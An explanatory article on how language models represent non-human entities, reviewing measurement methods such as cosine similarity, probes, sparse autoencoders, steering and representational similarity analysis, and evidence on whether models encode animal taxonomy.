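# How language models represent non-human entities and the similarities they encode

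## How can one tell which things a language model treats as alike?

A language model is a neural network that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. To do this, it converts every word into a long list of numbers, and some words' lists are closer together than others. Researchers treat this closeness as evidence of how the network organises the things that words name. It is not obvious what closeness reflects for animals, objects, institutions, software and AI systems. It could reflect how they work, in which case everything that regulates itself by feedback would have lists close together, or it could reflect what kind of thing people take each of them to be.

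### From a name to a list of numbers

A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the model, cuts a sentence such as "The dog slept while the bank repaired its database" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words such as "dog," "bank" and "database" usually stay whole. The model then looks up a stored list of numbers for each token. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, each list has 4,096 numbers, and at this stage the list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about mortgages or rivers.

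Thirty-two layers follow. In each layer, attention heads copy information into a position from the positions before it, and a feed-forward block (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to that position's running list. The list at a given position after a given layer is an *activation*, and the activation at the last position after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

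A position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, as Laubrock explains in *Represented but misread* (2026). The three names therefore have different context to draw on. "Dog" follows only "The", so its activation can hold little beyond dogs in general. The words before "bank" describe a sleeping dog, which hardly settles what sort of bank it is, and the words that would settle it come too late to change its activation. "Database" comes last and can draw on both of the other names. If "bank" and "database" turn out close together here, part of the reason may be that "bank" is part of the context for "database". The usual remedy is to put every name into the same template, such as "Here is a fact about the", and to take the activation at the name.

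A rarer name may have no single position from which to take its activation. A tokenizer may split "PostgreSQL" or "Bundesbank" into several pieces, which the early layers must then assemble. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how well this works in Llama 2-7B. They took English words that the tokenizer keeps whole, also gave the model a split version of each, and compared the two activations near the end of the network. The split version of "folder" was almost identical to the whole word, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means the same direction). The split version of "food", which begins with the same fragment, reached only 0.51. The split and whole versions led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time in the best-assembled fifth of words, and 24% in the worst fifth. Two names can therefore look unalike because the model failed to assemble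 one of them.

There is some agreement on using the last fragment of a split name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, a 2024 paper on split words, reviews earlier findings that facts about a name of several tokens collect at its last token, and explains that a model cannot connect "Space" with Seattle before it has received "Needle". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that attention heads behave consistently with this, since the second fragment draws heavily on the first in layers 2 and 3 and much less afterwards. Other researchers average over the fragments or take the first one. *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (2024), a survey, concludes that such shortcuts do little harm when only a few items split, but that splitting can be widespread for particular kinds of expression. It is probably widespread among the software products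 in a list of animals and software products, because "cat" stays whole and many product names do not, so some of the distance between the two groups would come from the tokenizer.

The choice of layer also matters. Busigin and Pinter used the second-to-last layer because the final layer reshapes the activation to predict the next token. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme case from Mamba, a type of model that carries a running summary of the text. The final summaries of ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, stock markets and pizza, had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same network's outputs over all tokens instead lowered the figure to 0.453.

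There is less evidence about the effect of the template's wording. In pilot work by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written a set of German chat messages, using five versions of the prompt. Across the prompts, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the two kinds of message with scores from 0.69 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores come from the model's answers rather than its activations, so they show only how much a measurement on the same items can vary. Still, a grouping that appears under one template but not another is weak evidence that the model treats those things as alike.

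### What it means to represent something

Saying that a model represents dogs as animals can mean only that a linear classifier, trained on labelled examples, can recover this information from the model's activations. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) uses "represents" in this sense and notes that it does not imply that the model has the concept or can use it when generating text. In that paper, a classifier on the activations of Qwen3.8 27B got 66.7% right in a three-way test of how strongly a speaker stressed each word, but the model did not report what the classifier had recovered when prompted directly.

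Information is easy to recover from activations because the input determines every one of them. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that nobody can claim activations hold information absent from the text. How the network arranges that information, and whether the rest of the computation depends on it, can change from layer to layer.

A model's answers do not always reflect the distinctions in its activations. Laubrock compared six open *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with their *post-trained* versions, which have had further training to act as assistants. Classifiers using the models' activations could reliably tell German texts by human writers from those by AI. The models' own answers did not separate the texts well and often ranked them in the wrong order, and post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference on average. Post-training had the opposite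 effect when the models judged the truth of statements with and without "not". The truth could be recovered almost perfectly from every model's activations, but several base models did not use it in their answers, and post-training corrected this. A model's answer to "is a bank more like a dog or a thermostat?" and its activations for "bank" are therefore only weak evidence about each other.

Philosophers also use "represent" in a stronger sense. Structural accounts hold that a system represents something when relations inside the system mirror relations outside it, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that mirroring alone is far too common to count. Distances among states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in another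 galaxy, but that wouldn't mean the frog represents the asteroids. Later processing must also be sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success at its task must depend on the match.

Closeness does not clearly meet the condition of sensitivity. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which adding one fixed list of numbers pushed a model from a country towards its capital, such as from Poland to Warsaw, although the addition had no effect in 37% of cases. So a model can depend on a particular offset between activations. Williams thinks experiments still need to show whether anything in the network depends on distance in general, since "dog" and "wolf" could be close together without any later step using that closeness.

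### Five ways the names could group

The least interesting possibility is that a model groups names by the words around them. In Williams's illustration, "country", "town" and "city" form one cluster and "income", "payment" and "costs" another. A model trained only on text could form these clusters by tracking which words appear in the same places. It would also put "dog" near "leash" and "bank" near "loan". Any other explanation has to explain the evidence better than this one, because people write about things in ways that reflect their kinds, their uses and how they work. Williams makes the same objection to findings about colour. If the activations of "violet" and "navy" mirror the colours, that may be only because the statistics of colour words already do.

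*Taxonomic category* is membership in a hierarchy of kinds. A dog shares a narrow group with a wolf, a broader one with a seal, and a much broader one with a goldfish. *Social category* is a grouping that people make by use, role or standing. Dogs and goldfish belong together in this sense because both are pets, and a bank can be grouped with an insurer or a court.

A model might also treat things as alike because people attribute similar minds to them, whether or not they have minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes two dimensions along which people attribute mental capacities. *Agency* covers planning, self-control and communication, and *experience* covers feeling, pain and hunger. A bank plans and communicates, so it might be close to a dog on agency, but it should be far from one on experience.

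Things of different kinds can also be alike through *shared computation*, which means they process information in the same way. A central bank measures inflation, compares it with a target and moves interest rates to shrink the difference. A thermostat does the same with temperature. A dog following a scent and a database looking up a record are both searching. Shared computation groups the central bank with the thermostat. Taxonomy and social role would not, though co-occurrence might if enough textbooks compare the two. The term describes how the things themselves process information. If a model runs "dog" and "bank" through the same internal components, this may be only because both words are nouns, so it does not show whether dogs and banks process information alike.

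In practice, it is hard to tell which principle a model follows because the principles agree on most pairs. Dogs and wolves share ancestors, have similar nervous systems, appear in the same sentences and seem to have similar minds, so their closeness in the model supports nearly every principle. Pairs on which the principles disagree are much more informative.

### Cosine similarity and the shared component

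The simplest measure treats each activation as an arrow from the origin and takes the cosine of the angle between two of them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result ranges from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). To compare "dog" with "bank", one puts each word into the template, records the activations at one layer, and computes this number.

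A large shared component can make all activations look alike. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the two names gave (10, 1) and (10, -1). Their dot product is 100 - 1 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. It is this high almost entirely because both have 10 as their first entry. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), whose cosine is -1.

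The -1 is also misleading. Lists that have had their own mean subtracted must add up to zero, so on average they point away from each other. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) shows that for K lists with equal lengths after the subtraction, the average cosine is -1/(K-1), whatever the lists were. With two names that is always -1, so even two breeds of terrier would appear to be perfect opposites. The mean therefore has to come from a broader sample. Suppose (10, 0) is the average over thousands of other names, and a third name is at (10, 3). Before the subtraction, its cosine with (10, 1) is 0.982, hardly different from the 0.980 between the original pair. Afterwards it is 1, while the original pair's is -1. This difference is informative because the mean no longer comes from the names being compared.

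Activations in real models crowd heavily into one direction, a problem called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that the average cosine between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the shared component directly. In GPT-2, the average activation over all tokens in the vocabulary grows in length from 35 to 379 across the layers, and by the last layer a typical token lies only about 0.3 of that length away from the average. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five entries of the activation vector dominate the cosine in the models it tested, and that these entries correlate more with a token's position and with punctuation than with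 its meaning.

Subtracting a mean improves some comparisons but not others. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's activations for demographic groups with survey data about the same groups. The subtraction raised the correlation across all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within a single type of group, which was the comparison that mattered for the study. Similarly, with names of things, the subtraction could easily make the difference between animals and software clearer but the order among the animals less clear.

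Word frequency can also distort cosine similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines from BERT, an older language model, understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgments. This could affect comparisons involving "dog" and "bank", which are far more frequent than "axolotl".

A more basic problem is that the cosine can be arbitrary, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove for certain linear models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* If a model's output depends only on products between two sets of lists of numbers, multiplying one entry by three throughout the first set and dividing it by three throughout the second leaves every output the same. But the lists (1, 1) and (1, -1) in the first set become (3, 1) and (3, -1), and their cosine rises from 0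 to 0.8. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it is a reason for caution there. After sensible centring, a high cosine therefore shows that two activations depart from the average in a similar direction, but not which property they share.

### Probes

A *probe* asks about one named property. To test whether a model separates animals from other things, a researcher collects activations for a few hundred names, labels each as animal or not, and fits a formula of the form

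$$p(\text{animal})=\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$$

where *a* is the activation, *w* a list of weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted formula then has to classify names that played no part in the fitting. If it succeeds, the property is linearly recoverable at that layer, and *w* gives a *direction*, a line through the space of activations along which animals and other things differ.

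The probe may have done the work itself, however. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Their remedy is a *control task*. They gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, so that a probe can only succeed by memorising which word is which, and they defined

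$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5. Its accuracy is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0).

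Control tasks have their own limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that did well on random labels (74.48%), although other tests suggested that it added little of its own. The paper disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Lists of names pose a simpler problem. As Hewitt and Liang note, random labels carry over only to words in the probe's training data. If every test name is new, accuracy on the control task will be at chance, and any probe that beats chance on the real labels will look selective. A more demanding test is to hold out a whole family, for instance by fitting the probe on mammals and testing it on insects.

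Controls work best when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained control probes on random labels that depended only on position, to check whether its main probes were just recovering how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. For names, the shortcuts to rule out would be word frequency and token count.

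A probe's accuracy is also more informative when compared with a baseline that uses no language model. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether two models, BART and T5, keep track of objects in a text adventure, for example whether a chest is empty after the player picks up the key. They averaged the activations over the tokens that name each object and fitted a probe to the result. The probe got every fact right for 95.2% of the objects in BART and 96.9% in T5. The figure without any language model was 81.8%, so the evidence that the models track objects is the difference of about 14 points.

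### Features that nobody asked for

Probes only find properties that somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that takes an activation *a*, computes a much longer list of feature values *f*, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from those few:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1a+b_1),\qquad \hat a=W_2f+b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt list â as close to *a* as possible, with a penalty for each active feature, so a feature tends to be active only when it improves the match enough to outweigh the penalty. Researchers then collect the texts on which a given feature is strongest and try to identify what those texts have in common. If one feature is strong on "dog", "wolf" and "seal" and inactive on "bank", the model's activations for the three animals share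 a component, and researchers did not have to propose the category beforehand.

A feature's label is still a human guess. A feature that responds strongly to both "thermostat" and "central bank" could represent feedback control, but it could just as well represent things that have a target, or words common in textbooks, and only further examples can distinguish these. The cosine problem also affects tests of whether a second training run would find the same features. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined a method that was claimed to produce unusually stable features. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the cluster centres that the method starts from had an average cosine of 0.362 with each other, which fell to 0.002 after centring. Any features that stay near those centres look stable whether or not they capture anything.

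### Steering and circuits

To find out whether a property matters to the output, one has to interfere. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$a\leftarrow a+\lambda\hat w$$

Here ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1, and λ sets the strength of the push. For example, one could push the activation of "bank" along an "animal" direction and see whether "eats" becomes a more likely continuation and "lends" a less likely one. Almost any large push changes something, so the effect needs a comparison. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) repeats the push at the same place along random directions of equal length, and counts an effect only when it falls well outside the spread of effects from those random pushes. A positive result shows that the output depends more on the chosen direction than on an arbitrary one.

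Xun's results show the risk of skipping this step. In the Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and at eight stages of training, probes recovered the answers to a set of simple tasks almost perfectly from the earliest stage. Yet shifting the models' activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. It made the answers worse in four and better in one. This single-author study tested only the simplest form of this intervention, and Xun does not claim that others would fail as well. Still, the results show that a probe's accuracy is not enough to conclude that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

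Steering tests a direction, whereas *circuit discovery* is a search for the components that produce a behaviour. Its basic tool is *activation patching*. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second run's result moves towards the first's.

Busigin and Pinter traced how a model assembles split words by copying internal outputs from one run to another. In one pair, the model assembles "po" and "or" into "poor" well, but assembles "err" and "or" into "error" badly. The final fragment is the same, so any difference must come from the first. When they copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, as they count from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the result moved 53% of the way towards "poor". Three attention heads accounted for most of this shift. For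 pairs that share the first fragment, copying the attention output made almost no difference, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward block closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward block uses it to form the word. To check that the effect was specific to split words, they did the same copying between ordinary two-word phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

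In a successful causal result like this one, researchers name the components involved, measure their share of the effect, and show that the effect is small in a comparison case. Researchers have also used such interventions to study where a model passes a property from a category to its members. They can easily claim too much, however, when the search itself optimises for an effect. *Perturbation* (2026) notes that distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to find a direction with a hypothesised causal role, finds such directions even in untrained models, where there is nothing to discover.

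### Comparing whole tables of similarities

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare a monkey's brain with a human's without matching up neurons. It compares tables. For a set of N names, compute the distance between the activations of every pair. Build a second table for the same names from some other source, such as human ratings, another model, or a hypothesis. Then correlate the two:

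$$D_{ij}=d(x_i,x_j),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}=\rho\,(D^{\text{model}},D^{\text{other}})$$

Each pair counts once, so "dog", "wolf", "central bank" and "thermostat" give six pairs. The score ρ is usually a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. A hypothesis table based on taxonomy places dog and wolf closest together, while one based on feedback control places the central bank and the thermostat closest. A high ρ means that the model's distances are in nearly the same order as the hypothesis table's.

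The obvious way to judge whether a correlation is high is to compare it with the score of an untrained version of the same model. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested models on vowels, whose proper arrangement can be measured from the sound itself. Trained speech and audio models scored 0.90 against this arrangement, networks of the same design with random weights scored 0.50, and a model trained on pictures, which had never processed a sound, scored 0.33. A correlation of 0.4 on names of things might therefore reflect no learning at all.

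In a comparison using vowels, the choice of items mattered more than the effect under study. Trained models led simple sound measurements by about 0.05, but replacing some vowels with the same number of others changed that lead by 0.146 on average. Adding more vowels barely changed it. Names of things may behave differently, but choosing a list of eight mammals and two banks still shapes the result, and authors rarely justify such choices.

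More data may not identify the right hypothesis either. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) generated artificial similarity judgments from known networks and checked which network fitted them best. Even with millions of judgments, the network that had produced them was the best fit less than 80% of the time.

The most serious problem is that two tables can match even when the systems behind them respond to different properties. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. For example, one system might register only how shiny objects are, and another only their shape. Both would place balloons near light bulbs and dogs far away, so the two systems would get a high RSA similarity score.

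They built such a case. One image network learned to classify ordinary photographs. A second learned from copies in which a single pixel indicated the category, and they placed the pixels so that categories the first network represented as far apart had pixels far apart in the picture. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. On pictures that contained the pixel, its table matched the first network's about as well as two normal networks' tables match each other. Similarly, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from a macaque's visual cortex as well as a properly trained network did.

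Names of similar things tend to appear together in text. Words for animals, for example, often appear near other words for animals, so a table of co-occurrence and a table of taxonomy will largely agree even if no one designed them to. A model that tracks only co-occurrence will therefore score well on taxonomy too. Partial RSA, which holds a rival table constant, helps only with the rival tables that researchers have thought to include.

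Tables of distances can also differ between networks that perform the same computation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that functionally equivalent networks can have quite different tables. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a case closer to shared computation, in which two networks each calculated whether a sum was odd or even, but from different inputs. By RSA, they were less similar to each other than either was to a network that calculated only simple linear properties, because simple properties take up more of the activations than complex ones. For a language model, being an animal is presumably a simple property, and regulating oneself by feedback is a complex one. A model could represent both, and its table of distances would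 still mostly reflect which entities are animals.

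## Are animals arranged by biological classification?

Animals are a good place to start because a model's representations can be compared with biologists' existing classification. A dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and a bird is an animal but not a mammal. If a model arranges animal names by classification, its representations should reflect this nesting, and broadly they do. Researchers disagree about why, and it is less clear than it seems whether the model follows the biologists' classification or a different one.

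### How "animal" becomes a vector

The most detailed geometric account comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns only the very end of the model. For every token in its vocabulary, a model stores a second list of numbers, the *unembedding vector*, and it scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector with the final activation:

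$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

Here λ(x) is the activation after the last layer for the text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y. The token "dog" has the same γ in every text, so the account describes the model's vocabulary rather than how the model represents a dog in a particular sentence.

Park and colleagues first subtract the mean of all the unembedding vectors. They then *whiten* the result, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the vectors spread equally in every direction:

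$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

This removes the large shared component that makes raw cosine similarities hard to interpret. A matching change to the activations leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a direction represents only "animal". Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more probable without affecting unrelated choices, such as whether the next word is English or French. Park and colleagues also require that adding it not change the relative odds of different animals. If the direction also favoured mammals over birds, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

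Most of the geometry follows from this condition. Adding a vector *v* to the activation changes the log odds between two tokens by *v* · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). The odds of "dog" against "cat" stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with *v*. This holds for every pair of animals, so all animal words must share a single value, which makes a cat an animal to the same degree as a dog. With a suitable choice of origin, the value for all other words is zero. The shared value also gives the direction a natural length, so "animal" becomes a vector, ℓ(animal), that one can add to and subtract from others.

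The right angles have the same origin. If a push towards "animal" leaves the odds between mammals and birds alone, ℓ(animal) must be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. It must also be perpendicular to whatever "mammal" adds to "animal":

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp \ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{mammal}},\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}}\perp \ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$$

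In a made-up example, "animal" is the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). "Mammal" has an additional 1 in the second coordinate, giving (1, 1, 0, 0), and "bird" has one in the third, giving (1, 0, 1, 0). "Dog" is the same as "mammal" except for a 1 in the fourth coordinate, giving (1, 1, 0, 1). The cosine between dog and mammal is 0.82, between dog and animal 0.58, between mammal and bird 0.50, and between dog and bird 0.41. These angles reproduce a tree because two categories share exactly the coordinates of the ancestors they have in common.

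Sibling categories should form a *simplex*, the simplest solid with a given number of corners. Three siblings make a triangle, four make a tetrahedron, and none of them lies on the line or plane through the others. If the "bird" vector lay exactly halfway between "mammal" and "fish", any activation's score for birds would be the average of its scores for mammals and fish, so no text could make a bird the most probable of the three. A summary of the same work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, states that if the model has contexts that can produce every possible mix of probabilities over *k* categories, the categories' vectors form a simplex with *k* corners.

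### The test against WordNet

This proof is about ideal vectors, which training a real model may not produce. To check whether a real model has them, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges English words by the "is a" relation. They took the 593 noun categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. For each category, they fitted a vector on 70% of its words, looking for a direction along which those words all have about the same value, well away from zero. They used the other 30% to test the vector. If a category has a vector in the required sense, the held-out words should score about 1 on it and random words about 0.

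The held-out words did so for most categories. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector of "France", the values for the held-out words fell to about 0. The cosines between categories also followed distance in WordNet, with sibling categories such as mammal and bird close together. Results for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta, were largely the same.

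They also shifted the model's last-layer representation along the direction from "plant" to "animal" and measured the change in log odds. On average, the log odds of animal words relative to plant words rose by 5.13, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The average change between mammal and reptile words was only −0.06, but individual pairs varied. The standard deviation across mammal–reptile pairs was 1.22, enough to change the odds of one particular mammal against one particular reptile more than threefold in either direction. Words such as "cat" and "dog" are therefore only roughly equal in how strongly the model represents them as animals. This intervention is also weaker evidence than steering usually is, because the effect of a shift at the last layer is a dot product between stored vectors and is the same for every text. The experiment therefore can't show whether any earlier layer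 uses the category.

### Would random categories do the same?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the animal result, arguing that the right angles and simplices appear nearly everywhere, including places where they should mean nothing. The paper tested made-up categories of unrelated words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots for these categories looked much like those for animals, and so did plots from an untrained unembedding matrix.

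There are two reasons to expect even an arbitrary hierarchy to pass the perpendicularity test. First, random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosines typically differ from zero by about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which is about 0.02 in Gemma-2B, with its 2,048 dimensions. Second, whitening tends to make token vectors more nearly perpendicular. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all exactly perpendicular, and any hierarchy would then pass. Simplices are even easier to get, because a fourth random point almost never falls on the plane through three others, so four arbitrary categories almost always form a tetrahedron.

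In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and described those in the second version. One baseline gave each category a random parent. With random parents, the cosine between the parent and what the child adds to it was far from zero, so high dimension alone does not produce the right angles.

The other baseline, which used shuffled vectors, at first supported the critics, because parent and child were still perpendicular. This is roughly because every word in the mammal list is also in the animal list. The fit gives all words in the animal list the same dot product with the animal vector, so an average of mammal words has that value too, and the right angle follows by arithmetic whether or not the words have anything in common. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that some of the mammal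 words were missing from the animal sample. The real vectors stayed close to perpendicular, while the shuffled ones had cosines around −0.2, about nine times the typical size for random vectors in Gemma-2B.

The critics also objected that "joy" words look perpendicular to "sadness", when one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park pointed out that their plot contained no fitted vector for joy. With one, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. Under this account, one would expect a positive cosine between joy and sadness even though they are opposites, because they are siblings that share the parent "emotion".

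I think Park and colleagues have the stronger argument on right angles, and the critics have the stronger one on simplices. The reply includes no control for simplices and instead presents the definition of a vector's length as the contribution.

 The split-sample result needs real structure in the vectors. It does not tell us where the structure comes from.

### A tree out of word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. Their starting point is an observation about text. Words that are close in WordNet co-occur more often, so "tree" turns up with "plant" more than with "organism". They measure this with

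$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where P_ij is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* in the same short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the words' separate frequencies. M is zero if the two words meet only as often as chance would have it. On average it falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the tree.

Word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector, suits this kind of analysis because its vectors depend on M in a known way. The eigenvectors of M determine the vectors' *principal components*, the directions along which they vary, ordered from most variation to least. Nava and Wyart derived the form these components must take if M depends only on distance in a tree that always branches in two.

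A simple tree of seven words has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Swapping the plant and animal branches changes none of the distances, so each component can be chosen to either treat the two branches alike or give them opposite signs. The first component gives all seven words the same sign and does little to distinguish the branches. The second is positive on one branch and negative on the other, so it separates plants from animals. The next two are equal in size and separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

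The broad split comes before the finer ones because it has more words on each side, and those words co-occur with each other. With the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for organisms, M = 1.967e^(−1.235d) at distance *d*, the variance is about 3.5 for the first component, 2.7 for plants against animals, and 1.8 for each of the finer splits. Larger trees follow the same order at every level, from coarse to fine.

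They tested this on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, each with three levels of branching. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the leading components of the real vectors with the space the theory predicts. In word2vec, the two spaces matched much more closely than they did with shuffled labels, both for trees under "organism" and for trees under other words, such as "cognition". The match was about as clear for Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, with or without whitening.

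Nava and Wyart also ran the right-angle test of Park and colleagues on vectors built only from the fitted curve. The difference between each child's vector and its parent's was again almost perpendicular to the parent's vector, while random parents gave a quite different result. So the near-right angles don't require a model that has learned to keep "animal" separate from "mammal" to control its output cleanly. The angles in the co-occurrence vectors are not exactly right angles even without noise, so on this view the exact geometry is only an approximation.

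This does not prove that Gemma gets its tree from co-occurrence alone. The derivation covers word2vec, and Nava and Wyart say that extending it to the training of transformers, the type of network Gemma uses, remains a challenge. They also left out words that were ambiguous within their list. Still, their explanation deserves serious consideration because it is simple and predicts the order of the components as well as the angles. Park and colleagues did not try to explain why such vectors exist.

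### Inside the network

Analysing unembedding vectors leaves out most of the model and any name that takes more than one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the middle layers, across five domains: organisms, places, people, organisations and research topics.

Given a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they record the activation at the last token of "Osaka". The network turns it, through many layers, into something that favours "Japan". Those layers are not linear, but for small changes to the input a linear formula comes close:

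$$R(s)=Ws+b$$

Here *s* is the child's activation, and W holds the average rate at which the later activation changes as *s* changes. Sakata and colleagues then run the formula backwards from a parent, such as Japan, to get a vector in the space of its children, a sort of prototype for things that belong to Japan. They fit a separate map for each domain and each level, so one map goes from a species to its order and another goes from the order to its class.

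A new name goes to the parent whose prototype has the largest dot product with its activation. The test is fairly demanding, because whole branches are absent from the training data. For places, the maps learn from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and then have to sort Asia and Africa. There is also a causal test, which subtracts the prototype of the true parent at every layer, adds that of another, and counts a success if the other parent becomes the more probable answer. For organisms, on names that all four models could classify correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, the results were:

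| Model | Correct parent | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In every model, an animal's parent is fairly easy to read from the activations. How much the prototypes affect the answer varies far more between models, and in Qwen3 14B they mostly don't affect it. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model's answers may depend on something nonlinear. They compared methods in Llama 3.1 8B, using a somewhat different set of names. Averaging the activations of each parent's children scored 0.44 for accuracy and 0.18 for interventions, while their maps scored 0.72 and 0.57. The maps therefore capture information that a plain average misses.

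They also applied maps from one domain to another. Accuracy often held up. For example, a map trained on people could still sort organisms reasonably well. But interventions using the transferred maps mostly failed, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. The models seem to have no general representation of "belongs to" that works equally well across domains. Each domain has its own subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand.

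The arrangement inside those subspaces may still be similar. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of the prototype clouds using a topological method that does not require matching individual points. The average distance was 1.88 between pairs of the five domains and 4.87 between a domain and a set of ordinary nouns. Some of that gap could come from the processing, since the prototypes had passed through the fitted maps and the ordinary nouns had not.

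### Sparse features

A third approach starts from sparse autoencoder features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that activate together. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across a prompt correlated above 0.9, and dropped any feature that was active on more than 1% of ordinary text. This left a handful of connected groups of features for each prompt.

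This worked for 96% of swaps between countries. For example, when they switched off the group for China and turned up the one for Nigeria, the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. They also tried a task on animal taxonomy, but Gemma 2 2B could not do it accurately, so they left it out of the main experiments and discussed it in an appendix.

Deng and colleagues would not expect to find coherent groups of features for a task that the model can't do. The unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, an earlier model of about the same size, follow WordNet closely. Given the later model's failure, a tidy arrangement of animal words may not mean that a model can answer questions about how animals are classified.

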